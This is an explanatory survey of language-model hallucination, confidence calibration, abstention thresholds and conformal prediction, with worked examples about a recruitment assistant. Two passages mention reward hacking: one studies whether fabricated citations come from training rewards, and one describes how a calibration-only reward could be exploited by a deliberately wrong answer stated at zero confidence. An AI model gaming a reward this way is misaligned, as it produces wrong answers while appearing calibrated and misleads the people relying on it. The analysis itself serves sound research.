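Kalai and colleagues offer an explanation, starting with pretraining, of why models answer confidently when they lack the information. Some facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people, follow no pattern, so a model can learn them only by seeing them. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a calibrated model would be expected to give a wrong date for at least about 20% of birthdays, even if the text contains no errors. This applies to base models, which have only had pretraining. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for a general audience, stresses that such errors are avoidable because a model can decline to answer.

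A model that declines to answer more often than writers do in its training text becomes less calibrated as a predictor of text. It can still state calibrated confidence scores, because those concern whether a given answer is correct.

Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while declining to answer earns nothing. Developers who choose between models by accuracy will tend to choose the ones that guess. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The exception, WildBench, has a language model grade answers on a ten-point scale. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the version of their argument published in *Nature*, notes that WildBench's rubric could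 still rate "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains invented facts.

The proposed remedy is to penalise errors and state the penalty in the question. The instruction tells the model to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident, because a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points, a right one earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. With a probability $p$ of being right, the expected score for answering is

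$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero exactly when $p > t$. The penalty is 1 point at $t = 0.5$, 3 at 0.75 and 9 at 0.9. (The 2025 paper prints 2 for the middle one, a slip that the *Nature* version corrects.) If the recruitment assistant has an 80% chance of being right about an application, answering is worth 0.6 points at the lowest of these thresholds, 0.2 at the middle one and −1 at the highest.

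Kalai and colleagues tried this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using the 4,326 short factual questions of SimpleQA. All four declined to answer more often as the threshold rose, but not often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9 they all scored below zero, so answering "I don't know" to every question would have scored higher.

The researchers also tested a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice and declines if the answers disagree. On ordinary questions, this cut GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42% but raised its score with a one-point penalty from 0.05 to 0.28. A developer who looks only at accuracy would reject the safeguard. When the questions stated the scoring, the safeguard raised accuracy from 50% to 51% and the score with the penalty from 0.18 to 0.30. Accuracy no longer fell because the researchers changed the procedure so that, when there was no penalty,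 the model picked the better of its two answers and never declined.

### Objections to the argument

Better benchmarks may not change what companies sell. In an article carried by ScienceAlert, Wei Xing argues that users want confident answers to any question, and that working out whether an answer is certain enough takes more computation than guessing. Business incentives would then favour guessing, regardless of what benchmarks measure. This is an objection to the remedy more than to the diagnosis, and it applies less to a recruitment company, whose customers bear the consequences of errors. Kalai and colleagues concede that real users rarely state a threshold, and that sorting replies into right, wrong and declined leaves no category for hedged answers such as "I would guess...".

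A model may also ignore the threshold even when the question states it. Moon gave the same kind of instruction to twelve versions of small open models. At $t = 0.75$, they declined 20% of the questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain", they declined 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by less than one percentage point, when it should have raised it. Moon then removed the need for self-knowledge by telling the models how likely a candidate answer was to be correct. They scored 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it.

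The frontier models in the *Nature* study did respond to the threshold, so size or training evidently matters. Moon trained a small model (7 billion parameters) to decide by a stated threshold, but it did not consistently apply thresholds it had not been trained on. Moon also cites *I-CALM* (2026), in which a reward for declining to answer affected models' decisions far more than the size of the error penalty did.

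It is unclear whether rewards cause the guessing. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) examined invented references in answers to 900 questions about law, science and medicine. Across twelve versions of open models, the fabrication rate was 4.8% before post-training and 56.7% after it. Asking for citations made the post-trained models fabricate far more and the three original base models slightly less. This pattern would be expected if training had rewarded answers that look well sourced. But Naboulsi had also predicted, before collecting the data, that the increase would be greatest where fabrication was most tempting, and it wasn't. Instruction-following could also explain the results, since a model that has learned to follow instructions will produce references when asked. Naboulsi's verdict on whether the reward is the cause is "possibly, but not proven", and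 settling the question would require changing the reward during training.

The threshold arithmetic survives all this. How much of the guessing comes from accuracy-based grading remains open.

### Adding calibration to the reward

Damani and colleagues did change the reward, with stated confidence as the target. Their model reasons, gives an answer, analyses how uncertain it is and states a confidence $q$. With $a = 1$ for a right answer and $a = 0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

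$$R = a - (q - a)^2$$

that is, the usual point for being right minus the Brier penalty. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the average Brier penalty is $(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$, and the expected reward simplifies to

$$E[R] = p - (q-p)^2 - p(1-p) = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

For any given answer, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating a confidence $q$ equal to $p$, the probability that the answer is right. The expected reward is then $p^2$, which grows with $p$, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. In theory, therefore, the calibration term does not reduce accuracy.

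Both parts of the reward are necessary. Under the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0. Damani and colleagues warn that earlier methods which rewarded only calibration could be exploited this way. With the combined reward, an honest answer with a 60% chance of being right receives 0.36 on average, while the deliberate error receives 0. The log score couldn't replace the Brier term, because its penalties have no upper limit. An honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would receive 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, which is less than the 0 for a deliberate error.

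The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions so that the model would often lack the evidence it needed. They then tested it on similar questions and on six unrelated sets, ranging from trivia to graduate-level science. For comparison, they trained a separate model to predict when the version trained with the right-or-wrong reward would be correct.

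| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Accuracy on other sets | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Same, with separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Reward with Brier term | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

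On questions like those it was trained on, the model kept almost all of its accuracy and became well calibrated. On unfamiliar questions it was still the best of the four, but an ECE of 0.21 is poor, so the recruitment company would have to recheck the percentages on any new kind of application. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several incompatible answers to the same question, especially on unfamiliar sets.

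Most of the improvement came from adding the Brier term to the reward. When the researchers told the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward to analyse its uncertainty before stating a number, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier term reached 0.09 even without writing the analysis.

The Brier reward worked less well for mathematics. After training on mathematics problems, the model had the same ECE as the separate classifier on similar problems (0.10) but a lower AUROC (0.67 against 0.78). Brief supervised fine-tuning beforehand, on written examples of uncertainty analysis, eliminated the difference in AUROC but reduced accuracy on unrelated questions to 43.8%, compared with 50.9% without it.

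A follow-up, *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), identifies a weakness in this kind of training. Reinforcement learning can only reward numbers that the model produces. If a model states 95% almost every time, it rarely produces 40% and so rarely receives the higher reward that 40% would get on a hard question. The paper's remedy, CalibSFT, first fine-tunes the model to use a wider range of numbers and then applies the reward.

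### An inner state or a way of speaking

When the assistant outputs "90%", the number may depend on something the network has computed about this application, or the assistant may only be imitating how people talk. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) takes the second view, arguing that training on text teaches a model how people sound when they are sure, but not how reliable they are. The paper offers no experiment, but its argument fits well with the small models that state nearly 100% whatever the question. ffrench-Constant and colleagues also acknowledge that their figures may partly reflect how they worded the request.

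*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* summarizes a 2026 study of a model's internal activity, which found that the model computed its confidence while generating the answer, stored it at positions next to the answer and retrieved it when asked. The stored signal accounted for differences in stated confidence that token probabilities did not explain. This suggests that stated confidence reflects an internal state, since imitation of human phrasing alone would be unlikely to produce this result.

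But the internal state behind a stated confidence may be inaccurate. The same summary reports Miao and Ungar's (2026) finding that a network encodes its stated confidence and its calibration signal in directions at right angles to each other, so one can change without the other. Another study located circuits that raise stated confidence on wrong answers. These results fit the earlier finding that Gemma 4's reported confidence follows its commitment to an answer more than the answer's correctness. Most plausibly, the stated number often does reflect something internal, but ordinary training does little to make that internal state match the chance of being right. Damani and colleagues' results suggest that a different reward can bring the two closer, since the same base model ended up with an AUROC of 0.50 or 0.69 depending on the reward used in training.

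The company can test how much wording affects the stated confidence by asking for it in several ways. If the percentage changes a lot while the verdict stays the same, it depends heavily on the phrasing. This test won't reveal the false rule about old forklift licences, because the model would probably apply it with high confidence under any wording. Training with a Brier term could lower the stated confidence for those applications, but only if the training set included old licences that recruiters had labelled, and the company could use those same labels to correct the verdicts.

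## Abstention and thresholds with statistical guarantees

A confidence score affects an application only if the company ties it to a rule. Under the simplest rule, the assistant's verdict stands if its confidence is above a threshold; otherwise, the assistant abstains and a recruiter decides. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes such a system as two functions, one that produces an answer and one that decides whether to give it. Researchers call this selective prediction and judge it by its coverage and risk, which are plotted on a risk-coverage curve.

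### Choosing a threshold

If the company can put a price on errors, it can calculate the threshold. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this approach to Chow, who in 1970 derived the best trade-off between the cost of errors and the cost of declining to answer. Suppose a recruiter's review costs €5 and a wrong verdict costs €50 on average. If a verdict has a probability $p$ of being right, letting it stand costs an average of €$50(1-p)$. This is less than the cost of a review when $p$ is above 0.9, so the threshold is 0.9. A wrong "not shown" verdict may lose an applicant the job, so the company might put a higher price on wrong rejections, which would raise the threshold for them.

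This rule needs calibrated scores. In the batch of 1,000 judgments, the assistant's top group has a score of 0.95, which passes the threshold, but only 90% of the judgments in that group are correct, so letting them stand saves nothing.

Where costs are hard to state, the company can choose a target error rate instead. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) uses the loosest threshold at which the error rate among answered held-out cases meets the target. With a target of 10%, the assistant's top group just passes, with 60 errors in 600. But the true error rate could easily be higher than the observed one. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) therefore requires an upper confidence bound on the error rate to meet the target. The 95% upper bound for this group is about 12%, so it fails. It would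 have passed with 47 errors or fewer.

Trying many thresholds also raises the chance that one passes by luck. *Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) uses the Learn then Test framework, which treats each candidate threshold as a hypothesis to test and corrects for the number of tests. One way to make this correction is to fix the order of the tests in advance, say from strictest to loosest, and stop at the first failure. With a target error rate of 15%, the assistant's strictest threshold passes and the next one fails, with 150 errors in 900 cases. The assistant therefore uses the strictest threshold, answering 600 of the 1,000 cases and referring the rest.

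Developers can also train a model to say "I don't know", but this produces only one combination of coverage and risk. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) proposes testing the two approaches fairly by adjusting the confidence threshold on a model without this training until it answers as often as the trained one, then comparing their error rates. A company that uses a threshold can also change it later without retraining the model.

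### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction outputs a set of answers sized to contain the correct one at a chosen rate. Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed the theory over decades, according to *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021). The split version sets the threshold for including an answer using examples that were not used to train the model.

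Suppose the company wants the set to contain the correct verdict at least 90% of the time, so the permitted error rate $a$ is 0.1. It proceeds as follows:

1. Set aside $n = 99$ applications that recruiters have checked and that played no part in building or tuning the assistant.
2. Give each one a score equal to 1 minus the probability that the assistant assigned to the correct verdict. A right verdict with a confidence of 0.95 scores 0.05, and a wrong one with the same confidence scores 0.95.
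3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one ranked $(n+1)(1-a)$, rounded up. Here that is $100 \times 0.9 = 90$, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score.
4. For a new application, work out the score each verdict would have if it were correct. Include every verdict whose score is at or below the threshold.

If the 90th smallest score is 0.70, the set includes every verdict with a probability of at least 0.30. If an application has a probability of 0.85 for "shown" and 0.15 for "not shown", the set contains only "shown", which the assistant can output. If the probabilities are 0.60 and 0.40, the set contains both verdicts, and the application goes to a recruiter.

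The set can also be empty. The recruitment assistant has only two verdicts, so this happens when the threshold is below 0.5 and the two probabilities are nearly equal. An empty set therefore indicates a close call. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) treats an empty set as a sign that the input is too unusual to classify, but that interpretation doesn't suit this case.

Even if the sets contain the correct verdict 90% of the time, the error rate among the verdicts the assistant gives can exceed 10%. Suppose that, out of 1,000 new applications, 600 get a set with one verdict and 400 get a set with both. A set with both verdicts can't be wrong, so all 100 expected misses fall among the 600, where the error rate is 16.7%. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the two rates as different quantities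 that need different methods. A company that wants to limit errors among the verdicts it releases should use the upper bound described above.

### Why the 90th score is enough

The proof assumes only that the old cases and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. The scores then contain no information about which case came last. Independent draws from the same population satisfy this assumption.

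Let $V_1, \dots, V_n$ be the scores of the checked applications and $V_{n+1}$ the score of the new one, computed with its correct verdict, which nobody knows yet. Assume there are no ties. By exchangeability, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to $n+1$ among all the scores. Let $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-a) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up, and let $V_{(k)}$ be the $k$-th smallest of the old scores. The new score is at or below $V_{(k)}$ exactly when it is among the $k$ smallest of all $n+1$. Therefore

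$$P(V_{n+1} \le V_{(k)}) = \frac{k}{n+1} \ge 1-a$$

and whenever $V_{n+1} \le V_{(k)}$, the correct verdict is in the set. With $n = 99$, the probability is exactly 90/100. In general, rounding up adds less than $1/(n+1)$. The "+1" is there because the new case also occupies a rank. It also means that very small samples can't support the guarantee. With eight checked cases and $a = 0.1$, the rule asks for the ninth smallest of eight scores, and the only safe set is the one with every answer in it.

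The proof doesn't require good scores. Random scores would give the same 90%, but the sets would rarely help anyone decide. However, the scoring rule must be fixed beforehand. If the company rewrites its prompt until the 99 applications come out well, those applications are no longer exchangeable with new ones.

### Sets of answers and deleted claims

Free text has too many possible answers to score each one. Quach and colleagues sample answers one at a time, discard any that are low quality or closely resemble an earlier one, and stop when a score for the whole set is high enough. They calibrate the cut-offs for quality, similarity and the set's score with Learn then Test so that the set contains at least one acceptable answer at the chosen rate. In an idealised case where each sample has an independent 50% chance of being right, four samples are enough for a 90% chance of at least one right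 answer. If no combination of cut-offs passes the tests, the method abstains.

Quach and colleagues tested this on trivia questions, news summaries and radiology reports, with up to 20 samples and models that are now obsolete. The average error rate stayed at or below the target. But the user gets several answers and doesn't know which one is acceptable. If the model repeats its error, as with the old forklift licences, even 20 samples may contain no correct answer.

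*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) describes a method that returns a single text with doubtful claims deleted. Suppose the assistant writes that an applicant holds a counterbalance licence (confidence 0.95), issued in 2022 (0.80) and valid until March 2027 (0.55). Only the last claim is false. Deleting every claim with a confidence of 0.55 or lower removes the error, so this text's score is 0.55. The company computes such scores for 99 checked texts and takes the 90th smallest as its threshold. It then deletes every claim at or below that threshold from new texts. At least 90% of the shortened texts should contain no false claim, although a text with every claim deleted also counts as correct.

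Mohri and Hashimoto tested this on GPT-4, checking 50 answers by hand for each of three tasks. They scored each claim by how often it recurred in five further samples. For biographies, the share of texts with no false claim rose from about 25% to about 80%, with around half of the claims kept.

Deleting claims one by one can break an argument. If the assistant deletes "the issuing body only renamed this licence" but keeps "it therefore remains valid", the conclusion loses its support. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) describes a stricter standard, coherent factuality, under which every remaining step must follow from those before it. The guarantee then assumes a correct map of which claims depend on which, and such a map may not exist in practice.

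Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, accept or refuse whole answers instead of deleting individual claims. They multiply the confidence scores of an answer's claims and sample only from answers whose product is above a threshold, with abstention always available. On competition mathematics with Llama 3.3 70B, claim deletion left many solutions incomplete once the target reached 60%, while whole-answer selection performed better. On biographies, the language model used to judge usefulness rated a heavily cut text above a refusal, so the better method may depend on the task.

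### Controlling other errors

Emmenegger and colleagues choose their threshold with a version of conformal risk control, which limits the average of any loss between 0 and 1. If $L_i(\tau)$ is the loss on checked case $i$ at threshold $\tau$, the company picks the loosest threshold for which

$$\frac{1}{n+1}\Bigl(\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i(\tau) + 1\Bigr) \le a$$

The added 1 allows for the worst possible loss on the new case. With 99 cases and $a = 0.1$, the losses may total at most 9. For the recruitment assistant, the loss could be 1 when a wrong verdict goes out without review and 0 otherwise. The method would then guarantee that, on average, at most 10% of all applications get a wrong, unreviewed verdict.

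The method requires that tightening the threshold never increases the loss on any case. The error rate among answered cases can violate this, because a stricter threshold may remove a right answer and leave a wrong one. Emmenegger and colleagues face the same problem with sampled answers and solve it by replacing each loss with the highest value it takes at that threshold or any stricter one.

### How much text survives

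Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses*, compared three ways of deleting claims from long answers to medical questions. One applies a single threshold to everything, following Mohri and Hashimoto. Another adapts the threshold to features of the question and answer. Their own method, MACI, combines confidence scores from three language models and sets a threshold for each group of questions. It ranks an answer's claims by confidence and keeps adding claims until the product of their scores falls below the threshold. These are averages over 30 trials:

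| Target: answers with no false claim | Achieved by the three methods | Claims kept, single threshold | Claims kept, adaptive threshold | Claims kept, MACI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80–81% | 6% | 56% | 71% |
| 90% | 90% | 2% | 31% | 50% |
| 95% | 95% | 1% | 18% | 30% |

All three methods met the target almost exactly, as the theory predicts, but they kept different amounts of the answer. At the 95% target, even MACI deleted 70% of the claims, and it deleted 90% on a set of questions written by experts in various fields. The answers came mostly from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, so answers from newer models, which make fewer errors, would presumably lose fewer claims.

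The single threshold kept far less text here than the half that Mohri and Hashimoto reported for biographies. The tests used different questions and confidence scores, which probably explains much of the gap, since the amount of text kept depends on how well the scores separate true claims from false ones. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that empty answers inflate the usual success rate. They recommend also reporting the share of answers that aren't empty and the success rate among those answers.

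### What the guarantee covers

The 90% is an average over new cases and over the sets of checked cases the company could have drawn. A particular set of 99 may therefore give a threshold that is too loose or too strict. If cases are drawn independently from one population, most such sets will give a threshold with a long-run rate between about 83% and 95%. Quach and colleagues offer a stronger guarantee, that the rate will be at least the target for, say, 95% of the sets the company could have drawn, but this requires a more cautious threshold.

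Like calibration, the guarantee can hold overall and fail for a group. If 80% of applications carry domestic certificates, sets that contain the right answer for 95% of those and 70% of foreign ones still reach 90% overall. Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026) measured similar gaps in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*. They used a single threshold to delete claims from texts by Gemma 3 12B, with the target that 80% of texts would contain no false claim. The result was 88% for films but 65% for artworks.

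The 90% guarantee can hold even if the false rule about old forklift licences leads the assistant to confidently but wrongly reject every applicant who holds one. If such licences appear in 3% of applications, these errors fit within the permitted 10%.

Without further assumptions, no method can give a useful 90% guarantee for each individual case. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) reviews proofs that, when the inputs vary continuously, any method with such a guarantee must give prediction intervals of infinite expected length. Roughly, if no earlier case was exactly like the current one, the data can't rule out that the current one is an exception.

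The guarantee no longer holds when new cases stop resembling those used for calibration. A new client, a reworded prompt or an updated model can break exchangeability. Chen and colleagues found that error rates exceeded their targets when the calibration data came from a different model.

### Repairs and their assumptions

For known groups, the company can compute a separate threshold from each group's checked cases. The proof then applies within each group if its old and new cases are exchangeable and the group can be identified before the verdict. Rubashevskii and colleagues found that this brought all eight topics to between 79% and 81%. Separate thresholds require more labelling, and small groups get cautious ones.

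Another threshold, which a small network predicts from the prompt without group labels, cut the average distance from the target across topics from 6.5 percentage points to 0.9. The guarantee covers only the overall average, and results for single topics varied more between random splits of the data.

If the mix of applications changes in a known way, the company can reweight its checked cases. Suppose 80% of the checked cases had domestic certificates and 20% had foreign ones, but a new client's applicants are split evenly. Each domestic case gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each foreign case 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The company then adds up the weights in order of score, starting from the lowest, and sets the threshold at the score where the sum reaches 90% of the total weight, which includes the weight of the new case.

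Weighting assumes that only the mix of cases has changed and that the weights are right. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) estimates the weights from unlabelled prompts in the new domain, so the company would need the new client's applications but not the correct verdicts. Estimated weights can help in some cases but not others. Noh and colleagues calibrated on easy medical questions and tested on hard ones, with a target success rate of 80%. For questions with a medium risk of false claims, reweighting raised the success rate from 65% to 84% but cut the share of claims kept from 77% to 56%. For high-risk questions, the success rate fell from 77% to 75%. Weighting doesn't help if the rules change. If a new law invalidated the old forklift licences, the same applications would have different correct verdicts, and the old labels would be wrong.

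Some methods give more weight to recent or similar cases without knowing how the population has changed. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025) proves a bound for data that aren't exchangeable, but the bound equals the target coverage minus several error terms. A company would have to justify those terms with further assumptions about its data. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Language Generation with Nearest Neighbors* (2024) weights earlier cases by their similarity to the new one, and acknowledges that choosing weights from the data departs from the original proof's assumptions.

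The company can also adjust the threshold as results come in. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed a simple rule for this in 2021:

$$a_{t+1} = a_t + \gamma\,(a - e_t)$$

Here $a_t$ is the error rate used to set the threshold for case $t$, $e_t$ is 1 if the set missed the correct verdict and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ is a small step size. With $a = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.01$, a miss lowers $a_t$ from 0.100 to 0.091, which makes the next set more cautious, and a success raises it to 0.101. The long-run share of misses approaches 10% no matter how the applications change, but it can be much higher for a while after a sudden change.

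This rule requires feedback instead of exchangeability, because the company must learn the correct verdict after each case. If recruiters see only the applications that the assistant refers, they never see its misses, which occur only when it gives a single wrong verdict or no verdict. The company would also have to send recruiters a random sample of the accepted verdicts, and update the threshold using only that sample and the same proportion of the referrals.

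## How well the estimates hold up in tests

Most published comparisons of these scores use short questions with one right answer. The recruitment assistant will also face questions with several right answers, and new clients whose applications are very different from those in the test set. The scores generally do worse in both situations.

### Standard question sets

Wang and Zhang ran their 24 methods on two sizes of Qwen3, on DeepSeek-V3.2 and on GPT-5-mini, none of them a leading model by late 2026. The questions came from TriviaQA (trivia), HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts), CoQA (conversations about a passage) and TruthfulQA (multiple-choice questions that tempt models into false answers). Each model answered 500 questions from each set, with 50 more reserved for tuning. Methods that compare repeated answers used five samples at a temperature of 1, and GPT-5.1 marked the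 free-text answers. These are averages over the four models:

| Method | AUROC, free text | ECE, free text | AUROC, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, asked once | 0.72 | 0.23 | 0.76 |
| Stated probabilities for several answers, asked once | 0.77 | 0.14 | 0.79 |
| The same, averaged over five samples | 0.83 | 0.09 | 0.84 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.69 |
| Degree score | 0.78 | 0.14 | not tested |
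| DiNCo | 0.82 | 0.13 | not tested |
| SteerConf | 0.83 | 0.16 | 0.77 |

Asking the model to list several answers, with probabilities that add up to 1, worked better than asking for a single number. A single such list ranked answers about as well as semantic entropy and the degree score, which need five samples.

DiNCo and SteerConf are hybrid methods that combine several signals. DiNCo reduces a stated confidence if the model is also confident in incompatible answers. Suppose the model states a confidence of 0.70 for the answer March 2027, 0.30 for June 2027 and 0.20 for March 2024. DiNCo divides 0.70 by the total of 1.2, which gives 0.58, and averages this with the share of repeated answers that give March 2027. If that share is 0.70, the score is 0.64.

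SteerConf gives the model the same question in several prompts, some encouraging caution and others boldness. It multiplies the average stated confidence $\mu$ by the share of answers that agree and by $1/(1+\sigma/\mu)$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the stated confidences. If the assistant answers "shown" five times, with confidences of 0.3, 0.8, 0.9, 1 and 1, the average is 0.80 but the score is only 0.60. This penalty can lower the score too much. GPT-5-mini was right on 96% of the CoQA questions under SteerConf, yet the ECE was 0.44. Wang and Zhang attribute this kind of underconfidence to the model's strong reaction to the most cautious prompt.

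Plain averaging can cause a milder version of the same problem. On CoQA, GPT-5-mini's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.01 with a single sample and 0.11 when averaged over five, probably because a few stray answers pulled the confidence down.

No method was best on every dataset. The averaged list did best on TriviaQA, SteerConf had the highest AUROC on HotpotQA, and DiNCo had the highest on CoQA. On multiple-choice questions, SteerConf scored well below T3 (0.86), which has the model write an argument for every option before it assigns probabilities. T3 requires a list of options in advance, which is possible for the recruitment assistant because it always has the same two. Wang and Zhang conclude that hybrids perform well under most conditions, but BSDetector, another hybrid, averaged 0.78 on free text, no better than the degree score.

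Some of the differences between methods may be due to chance. GPT-5-mini made only 22 errors on the 500 CoQA questions when asked once for its confidence. With so few errors, an AUROC of 0.70 has a standard error of about 0.05, which is larger than many of the gaps between methods.

*The Origins of Stochasticity* tested 16 methods on small Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models and on DeepSeek-V3, first having the models answer without written reasoning. Its results on trivia show how far ranking and calibration can diverge:

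| Model | Degree score: AUROC | Degree score: ECE | P(True): AUROC | P(True): ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.76 | 0.38 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.84 | 0.19 | 0.49 | 0.21 |

A score can have an AUROC of 0.70 and an ECE of 0.50. Qwen3-1.7B got most of the trivia questions wrong, but its repeated answers agreed with one another far more often than they were right. The degree score was therefore much too high to serve as a probability of being right, although it still tended to be higher for right answers.

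The paper's survey lists the degree score, semantic entropy, perplexity and sequence probability as ranking methods, not probabilities, so a high ECE before recalibration is not a fair criticism of them. Wang and Zhang likewise compare such scores mainly by AUROC. P(True), however, is meant to be a probability, so its ECE of 0.53 on Qwen3-4B is a failure. Recalibration could largely fix this, because P(True) ranks that model's answers well. Recalibration could also lower the ECE on Llama 3.2 3B, but the score would still be useless for choosing which answers to check.

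*The Origins of Stochasticity* ranks the degree score and a related graph score highest on an average of seven measures across the Qwen3 and Llama models. That average includes some poor results. On 164 programming problems answered by Qwen3-4B, the degree score had an AUROC of 0.48, compared with 0.76 for BSDetector. A company that chose a score for its coding assistant based on the overall ranking could end up with one that is no better than chance.

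Agreement did better in a large test of long answers. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, evaluated four methods on 685,000 responses to scientific questions, using seven datasets and up to 20 models. Only agreement on the final answer gave well-calibrated scores. In instruction-tuned models, token probabilities clustered at the extremes and became unreliable. The result for agreement seems to conflict with the degree score's ECE of 0.50, but the two tests used different models, questions and ways of measuring agreement. Liang and colleagues also warn that papers define a correct answer differently and then compare their results as if the definitions were the same.

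### Questions with several right answers

Suppose the assistant has to name one safety course that an applicant has completed, and the application lists three. If the assistant names each course a third of the time, all its answers are right, but their entropy is $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$, the highest possible value for three answers. If another application lists only one of those courses and the assistant gives the same mix of answers, two thirds of them are wrong, but the entropy is still 1.10.

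Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, explain why disagreement works as a warning in one case but not in the other. They compare the model's probabilities $p$ with the true distribution of answers $p^*$, and define epistemic uncertainty as the gap between them:

$$\text{KL}(p^* \,\|\, p) = \sum_k p^*_k \ln \frac{p^*_k}{p_k}$$

The gap between the model's distribution over answers and the true one is zero when the two match. If only one answer is right, the gap equals $-\ln p(\text{right answer})$. High entropy guarantees a large gap in that case, because a model that spreads its probability widely can't put much on the right answer. Low entropy is weaker evidence of a small gap, because a model can keep giving the same wrong answer, but such errors must be uncommon if the model performs well on average.

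The guarantee does not hold when several answers can be right. For any model distribution $p$ over $K$ answers, the gap is zero if the true distribution equals $p$. But if the only right answer is the one with the lowest probability under $p$, that probability is at most $1/K$, so the gap is at least $\ln K$. Any score computed from $p$ alone is the same in both cases, so it can't distinguish them.

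Ensembles have a similar problem. Three models might each name a different safety course with complete confidence. They then disagree as much as possible, but their averaged prediction is perfect if the application lists all three courses equally.

To test this, Tomov and colleagues needed questions with known true distributions. They extended two existing question sets by counting how often each answer appeared with the question's keywords in English Wikipedia. For "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?", they counted heat 31 times, fuel 32 and oxygen 25. The resulting sets, MAQA\* and AmbigQA\*, have 468 and 2,553 questions. The researchers then measured how often a score correctly ordered two questions by the size of the gap, with 0.5 again meaning chance. These are the results for the base version of Gemma 3 12B, except that the last row compares three different models:

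| Score | TriviaQA, one right answer | MAQA\* | AmbigQA\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Linear probe on hidden states | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Disagreement among three models | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.58 |

On the most ambiguous questions, many of the scores tended to be higher when the gap was smaller.

These figures probably overstate the problem for a company that only needs an acceptable answer. A model that always answers "oxygen" to the fire question is never wrong, but its epistemic uncertainty is infinite by Tomov and colleagues' measure because it gives no probability to heat or fuel.

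Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, measured errors directly. They wrote 539 sets of three related questions, using GPT-5 for the rewriting and people to check the results. One version of each question had a single right answer. Another accepted any of several, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The underspecified version left out a detail without which nobody could answer, so the only correct response was to ask for clarification. They tested 16 methods on GPT-4.1 and four open models by rejecting the most uncertain answers, up to 75% of them. On their scale, 0 is random rejection and 1 is a perfect ordering:

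| Score | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, plus underspecified questions | All three kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |
| Degree score | 0.555 | 0.394 | 0.372 | 0.336 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| CoCoA, using that probability | 0.596 | 0.422 | 0.447 | 0.410 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

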